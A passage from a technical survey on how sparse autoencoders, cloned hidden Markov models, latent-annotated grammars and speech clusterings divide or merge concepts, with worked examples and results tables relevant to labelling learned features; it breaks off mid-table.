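Between these extremes, let $\alpha$ be the degree of absorption, like $\delta$ earlier. If the parent feature has strength $z_1$ and the child $z_2$, the parent latent's activation on a child input is $(1-\alpha)z_1$ and the child latent's is $\sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$. Let $A$ be the sum of $z_1^2$ over inputs with only the parent, and $B$ the sum of $z_2^2$ over inputs with both. The derivation by Jin and colleagues implies that more absorption raises the sum of lengths only when

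$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}$$

(They also give a version with the 1 inside the square root, which produces similar values when $A$ is much larger than $B$.) Below this threshold, more absorption lowers the sum of lengths. In the batch above, $A$ is 20 and $B$ is 5, so the threshold is one third. The sum at that point is 7.07, which is less than with separate latents, so minimising this sum alone would favour partial absorption.

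In real SAEs the threshold is usually lower. Jin and colleagues found a median $A/B$ of about 82, which puts the threshold near 0.10. They say their method has a theoretical guarantee against splitting and absorption, and they acknowledge that it depends on this condition. The condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked in their trained SAEs, and the exceptions had little absorption. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the direction in which this one penalty pushes, and the rest of the loss can still push the other way.

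Penalising the lengths of arbitrary pairs would merge unrelated concepts. C2R (short for cross-sample consistency regularisation) therefore pairs each latent $i$ with its nearest neighbour $j(i)$ by decoder direction and weights the penalty by their similarity:

$$L_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i^2 \left(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s activations over the batch, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero. Like OrtSAE, C2R searches for neighbours only within random groups of 8,192 latents.

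This weighting changes the result for small amounts of absorption. The weight is zero for perpendicular latents, so in the toy batch the full penalty is lowest with no absorption. The weight also provides most of the pressure against absorption in that batch, since it rises from 0 to 0.5 between separate latents and full absorption, while the sum of lengths rises by only about 5%. In this example C2R acts much like OrtSAE's penalty, except that pairs count for more when they fire often and strongly.

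An experiment without the weight suggests that the lengths matter too. Removing the weight lowered the absorption rate slightly, from 0.059 with the full method to 0.052, but made the reconstructions much worse. Their score for preserving the language model's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

### How the three designs compare

Jin and colleagues trained all three designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and L0 values from 60 to 120. At an L0 of 100 they repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The averages and 95% confidence intervals were:

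| SAE | Prediction score | Description score | Absorption rate | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Top-K | 0.9621 | 0.931 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.931 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.930 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 |
| C2R | 0.9628 | 0.931 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the worst reconstruction, although the gap in reconstruction is small. In their summary of the robustness tests, Jin and colleagues say that C2R had the least absorption in these runs, but their own figures contradict this. They report that Matryoshka SAEs also split concepts less than C2R over the whole range of L0 values. In the repeated runs, C2R split concepts less on average, but the intervals overlap, so these runs don't settle which method splits less. There was little splitting to remove at this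 L0, since even the batch Top-K SAE used only 1.1 latents per letter.

The intervals for C2R's and OrtSAE's absorption rates also overlap, but C2R's advantage is probably real, since its rate was lower in five further comparisons using other models, layers or training data. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the rate was 0.041 for C2R, 0.098 for OrtSAE and 0.035 for the Matryoshka SAE. On Qwen3-8B, the batch Top-K SAE had a rate of only 0.007, so there was little absorption to reduce.

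A test that uses latents for a practical task gives a similar ranking. Researchers train a classifier on data where two attributes are correlated, such as profession and gender. They then switch off the SAE latents for gender and measure how much better the classifier predicts profession. Jin and colleagues report scores of 0.117 for the Matryoshka SAE, 0.105 for C2R, 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.035 for batch Top-K. These scores are stronger evidence than low similarity between directions, because none of the designs trains for this test.

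C2R may handle rare concepts less well, because a latent that fires on few inputs in a batch has a short activation vector and so gets only a small penalty. Jin and colleagues answer that rarer letters showed no more absorption than common ones. But they describe the SAE in that test as a batch Top-K SAE, and if they trained it without C2R, the result is not evidence about the penalty. And even a rare letter such as Q is far more common than many of the concepts that matter in an audit.

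### Storing parents and children in the SAE

None of these designs records which latent is the parent of which, so the person writing labels has to work it out afterwards. *Tree SAE* proposes a dictionary in which every latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. If the parent latent $p$ is silent, its child $c$ is silent too:

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

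This prevents a child from completely absorbing its own parent, but a latent elsewhere in the tree still could. If the latent for "short" belongs to another parent, the "starts with S" latent can still fail to fire on "short". The loss is similar to that of a Matryoshka SAE in that each level must reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it. Training also periodically reassigns dead children to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly.

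A child latent that always fires with its parent may still be unrelated to it. In one Tree SAE, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so it could pass as the political latent's parent. *Tree SAE* therefore also trains a probe to recognise when the child fires, and requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe. This pair failed because the time latent's direction had little in common with the probe for the political latent.

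Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 Small had a larger share of parent-child pairs that met this standard than Matryoshka or Top-K SAEs of that size. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since the design enforces one half of the standard and the training loss encourages the other. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs. Their rigid structure left more dead latents, and some assigned pairs still didn't meet the standard.

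*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a two-level design. A top-level latent could end up only turning the latents below it on and off, with no content of its own to label. To prevent this, the design also penalises the error that remains when the top level alone reconstructs the activation.

Matching-pursuit SAEs, described in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025), leave the relations between general and specific latents implicit but choose latents one at a time. The SAE selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and selects the next to explain what is left, repeating this for a fixed number of steps. A general latent is meant to account for the shared part, and a more specific one is then meant to add a detail in a perpendicular direction.

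In the GPT-2 comparison, matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did worse than ordinary Top-K SAEs on both absorption and splitting. The way they select latents may explain this. If an activation is the sum of "dog" and "Labrador", each with strength 1, a pure "dog" latent matches it with strength 1, and a latent for the combination matches it with strength 1.41. An SAE that picks the strongest match would choose the combination latent, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the "dog" latent would not activate.

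### What changes for the person writing labels

The clearest gain with the Matryoshka SAE is that general labels such as "starts with S" have fewer exceptions. In the five repeated runs, about one in 28 correctly classified tokens counted as absorbed, compared with about one in five with batch Top-K.

Description scores, the usual check on labels, barely reflect this improvement. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, all four designs in the comparison scored between 0.930 and 0.931. Each latent had only 15 test examples, so an S latent that misses "short" would lose points only if "short" were among them. Someone choosing an SAE by its description score would have no reason to prefer the one with far fewer exceptions.

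The hierarchy also depends on decisions the designer makes before training. When Bussmann and colleagues used three nested dictionaries instead of five, absorption rose and the language model's predictions improved. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but predictions and description scores became clearly worse. Giving more weight to the largest dictionary also increased absorption somewhat. In C2R, raising the penalty's coefficient from 1 to 5 lowered the absorption rate from 0.135 to 0.059. These are reasonable engineering choices, but none is based on evidence about how many levels of generality the language model uses.

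A latent's position in a Matryoshka dictionary is therefore a weak guide to how general its label should be. Early latents help with many reconstructions, and a latent for a very common word can do that as well as one for a broad concept. A broad but rare concept, such as diseases of fish, may appear late or not at all.

Labels would be more useful if they still applied after retraining. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a Matryoshka SAE and select the smallest set of its early latents that accounts for 90% of those latents' estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss. They copy the encoder directions of that set into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch. They repeat this for seven rounds, and 197 latents are selected in both of the last two rounds.

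A label that describes when a latent fires has a fair chance of still applying in another SAE with the same encoder direction, although training resets the latent's firing threshold. A label that describes what the latent adds would need to be checked again, because each SAE has a new decoder. The 197 latents are only 0.3% of a dictionary of 65,536, and the selection favours latents with large effects on prediction, so an auditor interested in a rare concept would probably have to find and label it again in each new SAE.

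## How context divides one observation among many hidden states

Models with discrete hidden states also divide one concept among many states, but without a sparsity penalty. Suppose a model of an office building has one hidden state per place, and three of the corridors have the same grey walls. The label "grey corridor" then fits three states equally well. Each corridor leads somewhere different, so the model can predict what comes next only if it has a separate state for each.

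### States that share an observation

In the earlier model of vowels, consonants and spaces, a hidden state could emit more than one kind of symbol. *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs* (Dedieu, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a cloned hidden Markov model (HMM), in which each hidden state emits exactly one observation. Several states, called clones, emit the same observation. The emission table stays fixed, so training changes only the transition probabilities and the probabilities of the starting state.

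Let $K(x)$ be the set of clones of observation $x$, and $z_n$ the hidden state at step $n$. The probability of a sequence of observations is

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_N) = \sum_{z_1 \in K(x_1)} \cdots \sum_{z_N \in K(x_N)} P(z_1) \prod_{n=1}^{N-1} P(z_{n+1} \mid z_n)$$

Here the sum covers only sequences of hidden states that match the observations, whereas an ordinary HMM would sum over every possible sequence. The emission probabilities can be left out because each matching state emits its observation with probability 1.

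The restriction also reduces the computation needed for training. With four possible observations and 20 clones of each, training an ordinary HMM involves 80 × 80 = 6,400 transitions at every step. Training a cloned HMM involves only 20 × 20 = 400, because each observation limits the possible hidden states to its own 20 clones. Dedieu and colleagues note that a cloned HMM can express anything an ordinary HMM can, although it may need more hidden states.

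### A symbol that needs two clones

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) uses two sequences, ACE and BCD, to show why clones are needed. If both are equally common in the training data, a model with a single state for C can learn only that E and D each follow C half the time. It gives ACE a probability of ½ × 1 × ½ = ¼, and the same probability to ACD, which never occurs.

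Two clones of C solve the problem. If C₁ follows A and leads to E, while C₂ follows B and leads to D, the probability of ACE rises to ½ and the probability of ACD falls to zero.

Nobody marks which occurrences of C belong to which clone. The model learns this by expectation-maximisation (EM), which works as follows:

1. Set the transition probabilities at random.
2. Go forward through the data and calculate how probable each clone is, given the observations so far.
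3. Go backward and calculate how well each clone predicts the observations still to come.
4. Combine the two results to estimate how often each clone followed each other clone.
5. Turn these estimated counts into new transition probabilities, then return to step 2 until the likelihood stops rising.

Suppose the random start slightly favours one arrangement, in which A leads to C₁, C₁ to E, B to C₂ and C₂ to D, each with probability 0.6. On the sequence ACE, the path through C₁ has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the path through C₂ has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The posterior of C₁ is therefore 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. The same calculation gives C₂ a posterior of 0.69 on BCD, so all four probabilities rise from 0.6 to 0.69. Over the next three rounds they rise to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998.

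If the four probabilities start at exactly 0.5, every posterior is also 0.5, so training never changes anything and the two clones continue to act as a single state.

### Adding actions

In a building, what an agent sees next also depends on which way it moves. George and colleagues therefore add actions to the model and call the result a clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG). If $a_n$ is the action at step $n$, the probability of the observations and actions together is

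$$\sum_{z_1 \in K(x_1)} \cdots \sum_{z_N \in K(x_N)} P(z_1) \prod_{n=1}^{N-1} P(z_{n+1}, a_n \mid z_n)$$

The last factor is the probability that an agent in state $z_n$ takes action $a_n$ and ends up in state $z_{n+1}$. The actions are just numbers, and nothing in the model specifies that action 0 means "north" or that the places form a grid.

George and colleagues tested this on a simulated room with 48 locations and four colours, so each colour appeared in 12 places on average. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the CSCG recovered the layout of the room. Without the actions, it recovered the layout only partially.

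Observations are even more ambiguous in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026), which models how rodents learn tasks. Its maze has 105 locations and six tile colours, so each colour name covers 17.5 locations on average. The trained CSCG correctly represented the transitions between all 105 locations.

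For an auditor looking for "red", one concept is split across many states. Each red clone has perfect precision, but if the agent visits all locations equally often, a typical clone has a recall of only about 6%. The clones are still easy to collect because the emission table lists them all, whereas an auditor with a split SAE concept has no such list. For an auditor looking for a particular place, the colour name is a poor label, since only about 6% of the steps on red tiles are at that place.

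Sometimes the context doesn't yet determine which clone applies. In another experiment, George and colleagues used a room with two identical patches. When the agent started inside one of them, clones for both patches were active, and the ambiguity disappeared once it stepped outside. An audit can handle this ambiguity by adding posterior probabilities over clones, as a later section explains.

### Clones of letters and words

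The same model works on text. Dedieu and colleagues trained cloned HMMs on the letters of books such as *Paradise Lost* and *Moby-Dick*. They used 27 symbols (26 letters and the space) and 30,000 hidden states, or about 1,100 clones per symbol. In the *Paradise Lost* model, they could set about 99% of the possible transitions to zero without making the predictions worse, which left a typical clone with around 300 possible successors.

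A letter's clones separate the contexts in which it occurs, but several words can share one clone. In the *Paradise Lost* model, "battle" shared a clone of "t" with words such as "grateful" and "generate". Because of this sharing, the model could produce "rattle", a word absent from its training text. A researcher who had seen that clone only in "battle" might have labelled it too narrowly, as "the t in battle".

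A model of whole words would treat "bank" in a similar way. If different words tend to follow "river bank" and "savings bank", the model can predict better by using different clones. If the same words tend to follow "river bank" and "muddy bank", one clone is enough for both. The clones don't have to match dictionary senses. "Account" often follows "she opened a bank" but not "she robbed a bank", so using separate clones can improve prediction even though "bank" refers to finance in both.

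### Clones with the same future

A symbol therefore doesn't need a separate clone for every context in which it occurs. *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the sequences ADE, BDE and CDF. The symbol D occurs in three contexts but needs only two clones. One clone can cover D after either A or B, because the next symbol is E in both cases. The other covers D after C, where the next symbol is F.

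Two clones of a symbol predict the same future only if they agree about everything that follows, and they can agree about the next symbol but differ about later ones. Dedieu and colleagues generated nine-symbol sequences in which those that start with 0 end with 1, and those that start with 2 end with 3. The seven filler symbols in between, some of them chosen at random, don't depend on the starting symbol. To predict the ending, the model needs two clones of each filler symbol, one for each starting symbol. The filler symbol 7 is followed by 8 or 9 with equal probability in either case, so its two clones make identical predictions about the next symbol. They differ only in what they predict for the symbol five steps later, so an auditor who compared only next-symbol predictions would wrongly treat them as duplicates.

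Some clones really are duplicates. In the ACE example, suppose there is a third clone, C₃. If A leads to C₁ half the time and to C₃ half the time, and both always lead to E, the probability of ACE is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is the same as without C₃, so the surplus clone doesn't change the likelihood and training can leave it in place. An auditor who gave C₁ and C₃ different labels would be drawing a distinction that doesn't affect the model's predictions. This suggests using predictive equivalence as the rule for labels, so that clones with the same predictions share a label. A later section discusses this rule.

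### What sets the number of clones

The designer sets the maximum number of clones per observation before training. George and colleagues often allowed 20 for every observation, while Dedieu and colleagues recommend giving more clones to more frequent symbols. They justify this with the extreme case of a model that memorises its training sequence. Such a model needs a separate state for every position, so each symbol needs as many clones as it has occurrences.

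A well-chosen limit on clones can greatly reduce the number of states. In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences*, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the CSCG on images of handwritten digits. In one room, 16 of the 36 cells showed the same digit. Giving that digit 20 clones and each of the other nine observations 4 clones produced a model with 57 states, including one that marks the end of a sequence. It recovered the same connections between cells as a 201-state model with 20 clones for every observation. But they could choose these numbers because they knew the layout, and they say that how to add clones on demand is still an open problem.

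Within the limit, the training data determine which clones are useful. George and colleagues simulated a T-shaped maze where an agent follows one of two fixed routes that share a central corridor. The route determines which way the agent turns at the end of the corridor, so the CSCG learned separate clones of the corridor for each route. If the agent had turned at random, its earlier path would not have helped predict the turn, and one clone per location would have been enough. The number of useful clones depends on how the agent behaves as well as on the maze.

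Training can also merge places across separate experiences. In another simulation, an agent explored two rooms that overlapped at a corner, each on a separate walk. The CSCG used the same clones for the shared corner and joined the rooms into one map. It kept separate clones for an identical-looking patch elsewhere in the first room, because merging it with the corner would have contradicted the agent's movements. The joined map was correct, but two unconnected rooms with matching corners could have produced the same walks. The merge depended on the model's tendency to reuse clones, so a label such as "the corner where the rooms meet" would go beyond the data.

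Even with enough clones, training may not find the right division. On the nine-symbol sequences, Dedieu and colleagues gave the model the two clones per filler symbol that it needed, but standard EM still ended with an average loss of 0.556 bits per symbol, when the best possible value was 0.444. The difference amounts to one bit per sequence, because the model wasn't using its clones to record how each sequence began and so couldn't predict whether it would end in 1 or 3.

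Updating the transition probabilities after every 400 symbols, instead of after a full pass through the data, lowered the loss to 0.446. On sequences of 15 symbols, this faster method found the best solution from only some of the random starting points, even with four clones per filler symbol. Extra clones often help training avoid poor solutions, so designers have a reason to allow more than the final model needs.

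### Removing surplus clones

Viterbi pruning is a common way to remove the spare clones. After EM, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of hidden states for the training data. The researcher then drops the states that never appear in that sequence and recalculates the transition probabilities by counting. In the four-colour room, George and colleagues found that the most probable sequence used 48 states, one for each location.

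Pruning removes idle clones, but it doesn't merge duplicates that are both in use. If C₁ always follows A, C₃ always follows F, and both always lead to E, the most probable sequence for the data will include both clones, although a single clone would predict equally well. George and colleagues found such duplicates in the T-maze model, in the parts of the maze outside the shared corridor. They attribute the duplicates to the learning algorithm, which does not always use the smallest number of clones.

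Smoothing somewhat favors merging duplicate clones. It adds a small constant, the pseudocount, to the estimated count of every possible transition. Suppose there are 100 possible transitions and the pseudocount is 0.01. A clone that makes the same transition on all 100 visits gives that transition a probability of 100.01/101, or 0.990. If two duplicates share the visits equally, each gives it a probability of 50.01/51, or 0.981, so the duplicates predict slightly worse. George and colleagues credit the pseudocount with removing most of the surplus clones in a room where the model had 20 per observation but needed only seven.

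Weak transitions can mislead an auditor even when the clones are sound. Nikzad and colleagues first drew a map of every transition with a probability above 0.01. It contained all the real connections between cells, but only 16% to 44% of the connections it showed were real. When they kept only the connections that the decoded path used regularly, 95% to 100% were real, and no real connection was lost. Someone who labels a clone by the states it leads to should therefore check which transitions the model actually makes.

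### Too few clones

If an observation has fewer clones than it needs, one state has to represent it in several contexts. Van de Maele and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly collects rewards at locations A, B, C and B, in that order. The next reward after B is at C on one visit and at A on the other. A model with a single state for B can learn only that each follows half the time. In their simulations, agents without clones struggled, while agents with two clones came close to the best possible reward rate.

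The single B state is the discrete counterpart of a mixed latent. It is active only at B, so the label "at B" has perfect precision and recall, as "dog" did for the hedged latent in the earlier toy example. The mixture is visible only in the state's transitions, and a label such as "on the way to C" would be wrong half the time.

Besides a shortage of clones, similar-looking locations and incomplete training can cause mixed states. The CSCG of George and colleagues couldn't distinguish a few locations in the middle of a simulated empty 9-by-11-location room, where only the places near the walls looked distinctive. They also trained a CSCG on five rooms that contained the same 25 observations in different arrangements. When they stopped training early, many clones were active in more than one room. After full training, the overlap was much smaller.

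Rarely used clones may be more mixed than common ones. Nikzad and colleagues measure a clone's purity as the share of its visits that occur at its most frequent place, which is its precision for that place. In the room with 57 states, the average purity was 0.95 when they weighted the clones by number of visits, but 0.83 when they counted every clone equally. An auditor who checked only the busiest clones would overestimate how pure the clones are on average.

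### Evidence from the hippocampus

George and colleagues developed the CSCG partly as a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Some hippocampal neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when an animal is in a particular location. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, points out that the discoverers of place cells had already noticed that factors other than location also affected the cells' firing.

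For example, when rats repeatedly run two routes that share a corridor, some neurons, called "splitter" cells, fire differently in that corridor depending on the route, although the surroundings are the same. The clones in the simulated T-maze reproduced this pattern.

Learning itself provides a stronger test. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of hippocampal neurons in each of 11 mice over days or weeks. The mice ran along two virtual tracks, presented in random order, that looked the same except for one visual cue, which showed whether water would be available at a near or a far reward zone. Apart from the cue and the reward zones, much of each track was plain grey wall.

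At first, many neurons fired at the same position on both tracks. As the mice learned, activity just before each reward zone became less correlated between the tracks, even though the mice saw the same walls. Activity at the start of the track, before the cue, became more similar between the tracks, and the similarity at the end, after the last reward zone, did not change significantly. A predictive account would suggest this pattern, since a mouse at the start doesn't yet know which track it is on, and at the end the next trial is chosen at random whichever track it is on.

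Sun and colleagues compared the recordings with several artificial models. Some recurrent neural networks also ended up with separate states for the two tracks, but only the CSCG matched both the final result and the order in which the states separated. LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and transformers did not naturally produce the same pattern. The results are good evidence that the hippocampus separates similar-looking situations according to their place in a task, but weaker evidence that the brain uses the CSCG's learning algorithm, because a different process could produce the same sequence of changes. Some mice also had quite separate activity on the two tracks from the beginning.

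### Prediction and sparsity as causes of splitting

A "blue square" latent reduces an SAE's total activation whether or not anything different happens after a blue square. Separating two contexts with the same future would not improve a cloned HMM's predictions, but a cloned HMM can separate two grey corridors that look exactly alike. An SAE trained only on views of those corridors could not separate them, however large its dictionary, because identical inputs produce identical activations.

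The contrast is less sharp for SAEs trained on language models. The models' activations already contain information about the context, so an SAE can pick up distinctions that matter for prediction, as with the separate latents for "the" in different kinds of technical prose. But the SAE's training objective does not measure whether a distinction matters for prediction, so one that makes no difference to the language model's output can still get a latent if it accounts for enough of the activation vector.

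Cloned HMMs also produce something like composition, because they are in only one hidden state at a time. Raju and colleagues simulated an agent whose view depended on its location and the direction it was facing. Their CSCG learned four clones for each location, one for each direction. George and colleagues simulated a rat that ran four laps of a track with 12 positions and got a reward after the last lap. The CSCG learned 48 clones, one for each combination of lap and position. "The third lap" is a useful concept because it shows how soon the reward will come, but no single state represents it, so an auditor would need to group 12 clones, one for each position.

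This limitation comes from the fixed emission table. Each clone belongs to one observation, so training can divide an observation among several states but can never put two observations into one state. Van de Maele and colleagues saw this in an agent trained on a task with four rewards in a fixed order, at locations that changed between blocks of trials. A clone-based model that observed the reward locations directly learned a separate cycle for each block and had no state for "second reward" in general. They got such a state by having the agent learn the order of the rewards separately from the locations. After learning the order in a single block, the agent could apply it in 39 new blocks and had to learn only their locations.

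## Learned categories compared with human ones in grammar and speech

The hard part of labelling clones is naming the distinctions between them. In grammar and speech, experts worked out many such distinctions long before anyone trained a model in either field, and they have labelled enough data to count how often learned states match human categories.

### Splitting and merging grammatical categories

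The Penn Treebank is a collection of English sentences whose grammatical structure linguists have marked. Each word has a tag, such as determiner ("the", "this") or proper noun ("Bush"), and each phrase has a category, such as noun phrase. A parser can learn from these annotations how often each category is made up of a given sequence of smaller ones. But the categories are too coarse to predict these sequences well. For example, subjects are pronouns more often than objects are, and a grammar with a single noun-phrase category can't represent the difference.

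Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, let training find the finer categories. The treebank's category stays fixed, and the model adds a hidden subcategory to it, much like a clone. They start with 98 categories and repeat the following cycle:

1. Split every subcategory in two, with a random difference of 1% so that the halves can diverge.
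2. Retrain the grammar with expectation-maximisation.
3. For each pair of halves, estimate how much the likelihood of the training trees would fall if the two became one again.
4. Undo the half of the splits that cost the least likelihood.

They remove bad splits afterwards because testing each one in advance would take a separate training run. Also, some splits help only after other categories have split.

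The estimate in step 3 shows what makes a split worth keeping. At one place in a tree, let $i_1$ and $i_2$ be the probabilities that the two subcategories produce the words below that place. Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the probabilities of the rest of the sentence together with each subcategory at that place. With separate subcategories, the tree's probability is $i_1 o_1 + i_2 o_2$. If the two are equally common, merging them averages the $i$ values and adds the $o$ values, so the probability falls by

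$$i_1 o_1 + i_2 o_2 - \frac{(i_1 + i_2)(o_1 + o_2)}{2} = \frac{(i_1 - i_2)(o_1 - o_2)}{2}$$

This is zero if the two subcategories produce the same words or occur in the same contexts. The splits that remain therefore tend to connect the inside of a phrase with its context.

After six cycles, the grammar with merging had 1,043 subcategories and parsed as well as the grammar without merging, which had 6,273. About five sixths of the subcategories that splitting alone creates therefore made no measurable difference to parsing. After five cycles, merging raised accuracy by 1.1%. On development data, the F1 score for finding the right phrases rose from about 63% with the original 98 categories to as much as 90.7%.

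Six splits allow up to 64 subcategories for each category, but the numbers that survived varied widely:

| Category | Subcategories after six cycles |
|---|---|
| Singular proper noun | 62 |
| Adjective | 58 |
| Noun phrase | 37 |
| Verb phrase | 32 |
| Preposition | 27 |
| Determiner | 17 |
| Personal pronoun | 4 |
| Comma | 1 |

Frequency alone doesn't explain these numbers. Commas are very common, but a comma tag nearly always produces the same symbol, so dividing the tag gains little.

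### Which subcategories people can name

Petrov and colleagues list the three most frequent words in many subcategories of a smaller grammar, trained for four cycles. The last column here is one reading of those words:

| Subcategory | Most frequent words | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| Proper noun 14 | Oct., Nov., Sept. | Abbreviated months |
| Proper noun 12 | John, Robert, James | First names |
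| Proper noun 15 | New, San, Wall | First words of place names |
| Proper noun 3 | York, Francisco, Street | Last words of place names |
| Proper noun 10 | Shearson, D., Ford | None obvious |
| Determiner 9 | no, any, some | Words common in negative sentences |
| Determiner 0 | the, The, a | Articles |
| Determiner 8 | the, The, a | Articles |
| Determiner 11 | a, this, the | None obvious |

Petrov and colleagues found most of the word subcategories recognisable, and the grammar recovered most of the distinctions that linguists had added by hand. But a recognisable subcategory may still not match the concept an auditor wants. The two words in "New York" belong to different subcategories because they occur in different positions, so an auditor looking for place names would need both subcategories.

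Determiners 0 and 8 show the opposite difficulty. Their top words are identical, so anyone labelling from those words would treat them as duplicates, although they may differ in where they occur. The pronoun "it" is also the top word in two lists, one with "he" and "they" and the other with "them" and "him". Comparing these lists gives the useful labels, "subject" and "object".

The order of the splits also provides coarser labels. Determiners first split into articles and words such as "this" and "some", and the articles then split into definite and indefinite. At that point, "a" and "an" made up 71% of the indefinite subcategory, and "the" made up another 19%. In a subcategory one level down, "a" and "an" made up 87%. The label "indefinite" fits this finer subcategory better, but it doesn't need to be more specific.

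Phrase subcategories were harder to name. One clause subcategory occurs only at the top of a tree, and its first noun phrase often starts with a capitalised pronoun or determiner. The subcategory seems to pass along the information that a sentence is starting, which a label based on the clause's own content would not include.

The number of subcategories in each category was almost the same across four separately trained grammars. This suggests that the amount of splitting is stable, but the subcategories themselves may still differ between runs. Each subcategory comes from splitting a single category, so none mixes nouns with verbs.

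### Scoring speech units against phones

Speech models have no such restriction. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) train a model on recordings without transcripts. They cut the audio into short frames and cluster these with k-means, so each prototype in the codebook is the average of the frames nearest to it. The model then learns to use the surrounding audio to predict the clusters of frames in hidden stretches. The first round clusters MFCCs, which are simple measurements of the sound spectrum, and the next round clusters the trained model's activations.

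To compare the clusters with phones (single speech sounds such as the "s" in "sun"), Hsu and colleagues used a speech recogniser to match transcripts to the audio, which gave every frame a phone. They report three scores. With $i$ for a phone and $j$ for a cluster, the first two are

$$\text{phone purity} = \sum_j p(j)\,\max_i\, p(i \mid j)$$

$$\text{cluster purity} = \sum_i p(i)\,\max_j\, p(j \mid i)$$

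Phone purity is the share of frames that get the right phone when each cluster is labeled with its most common phone. It equals the precision of those labels, averaged over clusters and weighted by cluster size. Cluster purity finds the cluster that holds the most frames of each phone, then averages the shares of the phones' frames that those clusters hold. It therefore measures the recall of the best single cluster for each phone.

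The third score, phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), uses entropy. The entropy of the phones, $H(\text{phone})$, is the average uncertainty about a frame's phone in bits, and $H(\text{phone} \mid \text{cluster})$ is what remains once the cluster is known:

$$\text{PNMI} = 1 - \frac{H(\text{phone} \mid \text{cluster})}{H(\text{phone})}$$

A PNMI of 0 means that the clusters reveal nothing about the phone, and 1 means that they determine it completely.

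A small example shows how the number of clusters affects these scores. Suppose there are 50 frames of "s" and 50 of "z", sorted into clusters A and B, and that each cluster then divides in two:

| Cluster | Frames of "s" | Frames of "z" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 30 |
| A1 | 28 | 4 |
| A2 | 12 | 16 |
| B1 | 8 | 12 |
| B2 | 2 | 18 |

With two clusters, 40 + 30 frames get the right label. With four, 28 + 16 + 12 + 18 do. But the best cluster for "s" now holds only 28 of its 50 frames, and the best for "z" only 18. The final column below gives every frame a cluster of its own:

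| | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone purity | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Cluster purity | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| PNMI | 0.12 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Dividing a cluster can never lower phone purity, because each part can at worst keep the old label. It can never raise cluster purity either, because no part holds more of a phone's frames than the whole did. A new run of k-means with more clusters doesn't simply divide the old ones, so exceptions are possible, but the MFCC clusters of Hsu and colleagues follow the pattern:

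| MFCC clusters | Phone purity | Cluster purity | PNMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.099 | 0.255 |
| 500 | 0.356 | 0.031 | 0.287 |

Using five times as many clusters raised phone purity by only 0.02, while the average share of a phone that fell in its best cluster dropped from about 10% to 3%. At 3%, covering a phone takes at least 32 clusters on average. Improving the features made much more difference than adding clusters. With clusters of HuBERT's activations, PNMI was 0.575 at 100 clusters and 0.686 at 500.

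Hsu and colleagues warn against comparing phone purity between clusterings of different sizes, since purity reaches 100% when every frame has its own cluster. The example shows that PNMI has the same weakness. Their training results also suggest that small gains in PNMI should be treated with caution. When they used MFCC clusters as training targets, going from 100 to 500 clusters raised PNMI from 0.243 to 0.276, but the resulting model's word error rate also rose slightly, from 17.86% to 18.40%.

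### A score that counts the extra clusters

Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, use the V-measure, which also takes account of the entropy of the clusters. If $I$ is the information that phones and clusters share, then

$$V = \frac{2I}{H(\text{phone}) + H(\text{cluster})}$$

Dividing a cluster at random leaves $I$ unchanged but raises $H(\text{cluster})$, so the score falls. For the two speech models they tested, the match with phones was best at a middling number of clusters:

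| Clusters | HuBERT, phones | CPC, phones | HuBERT, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
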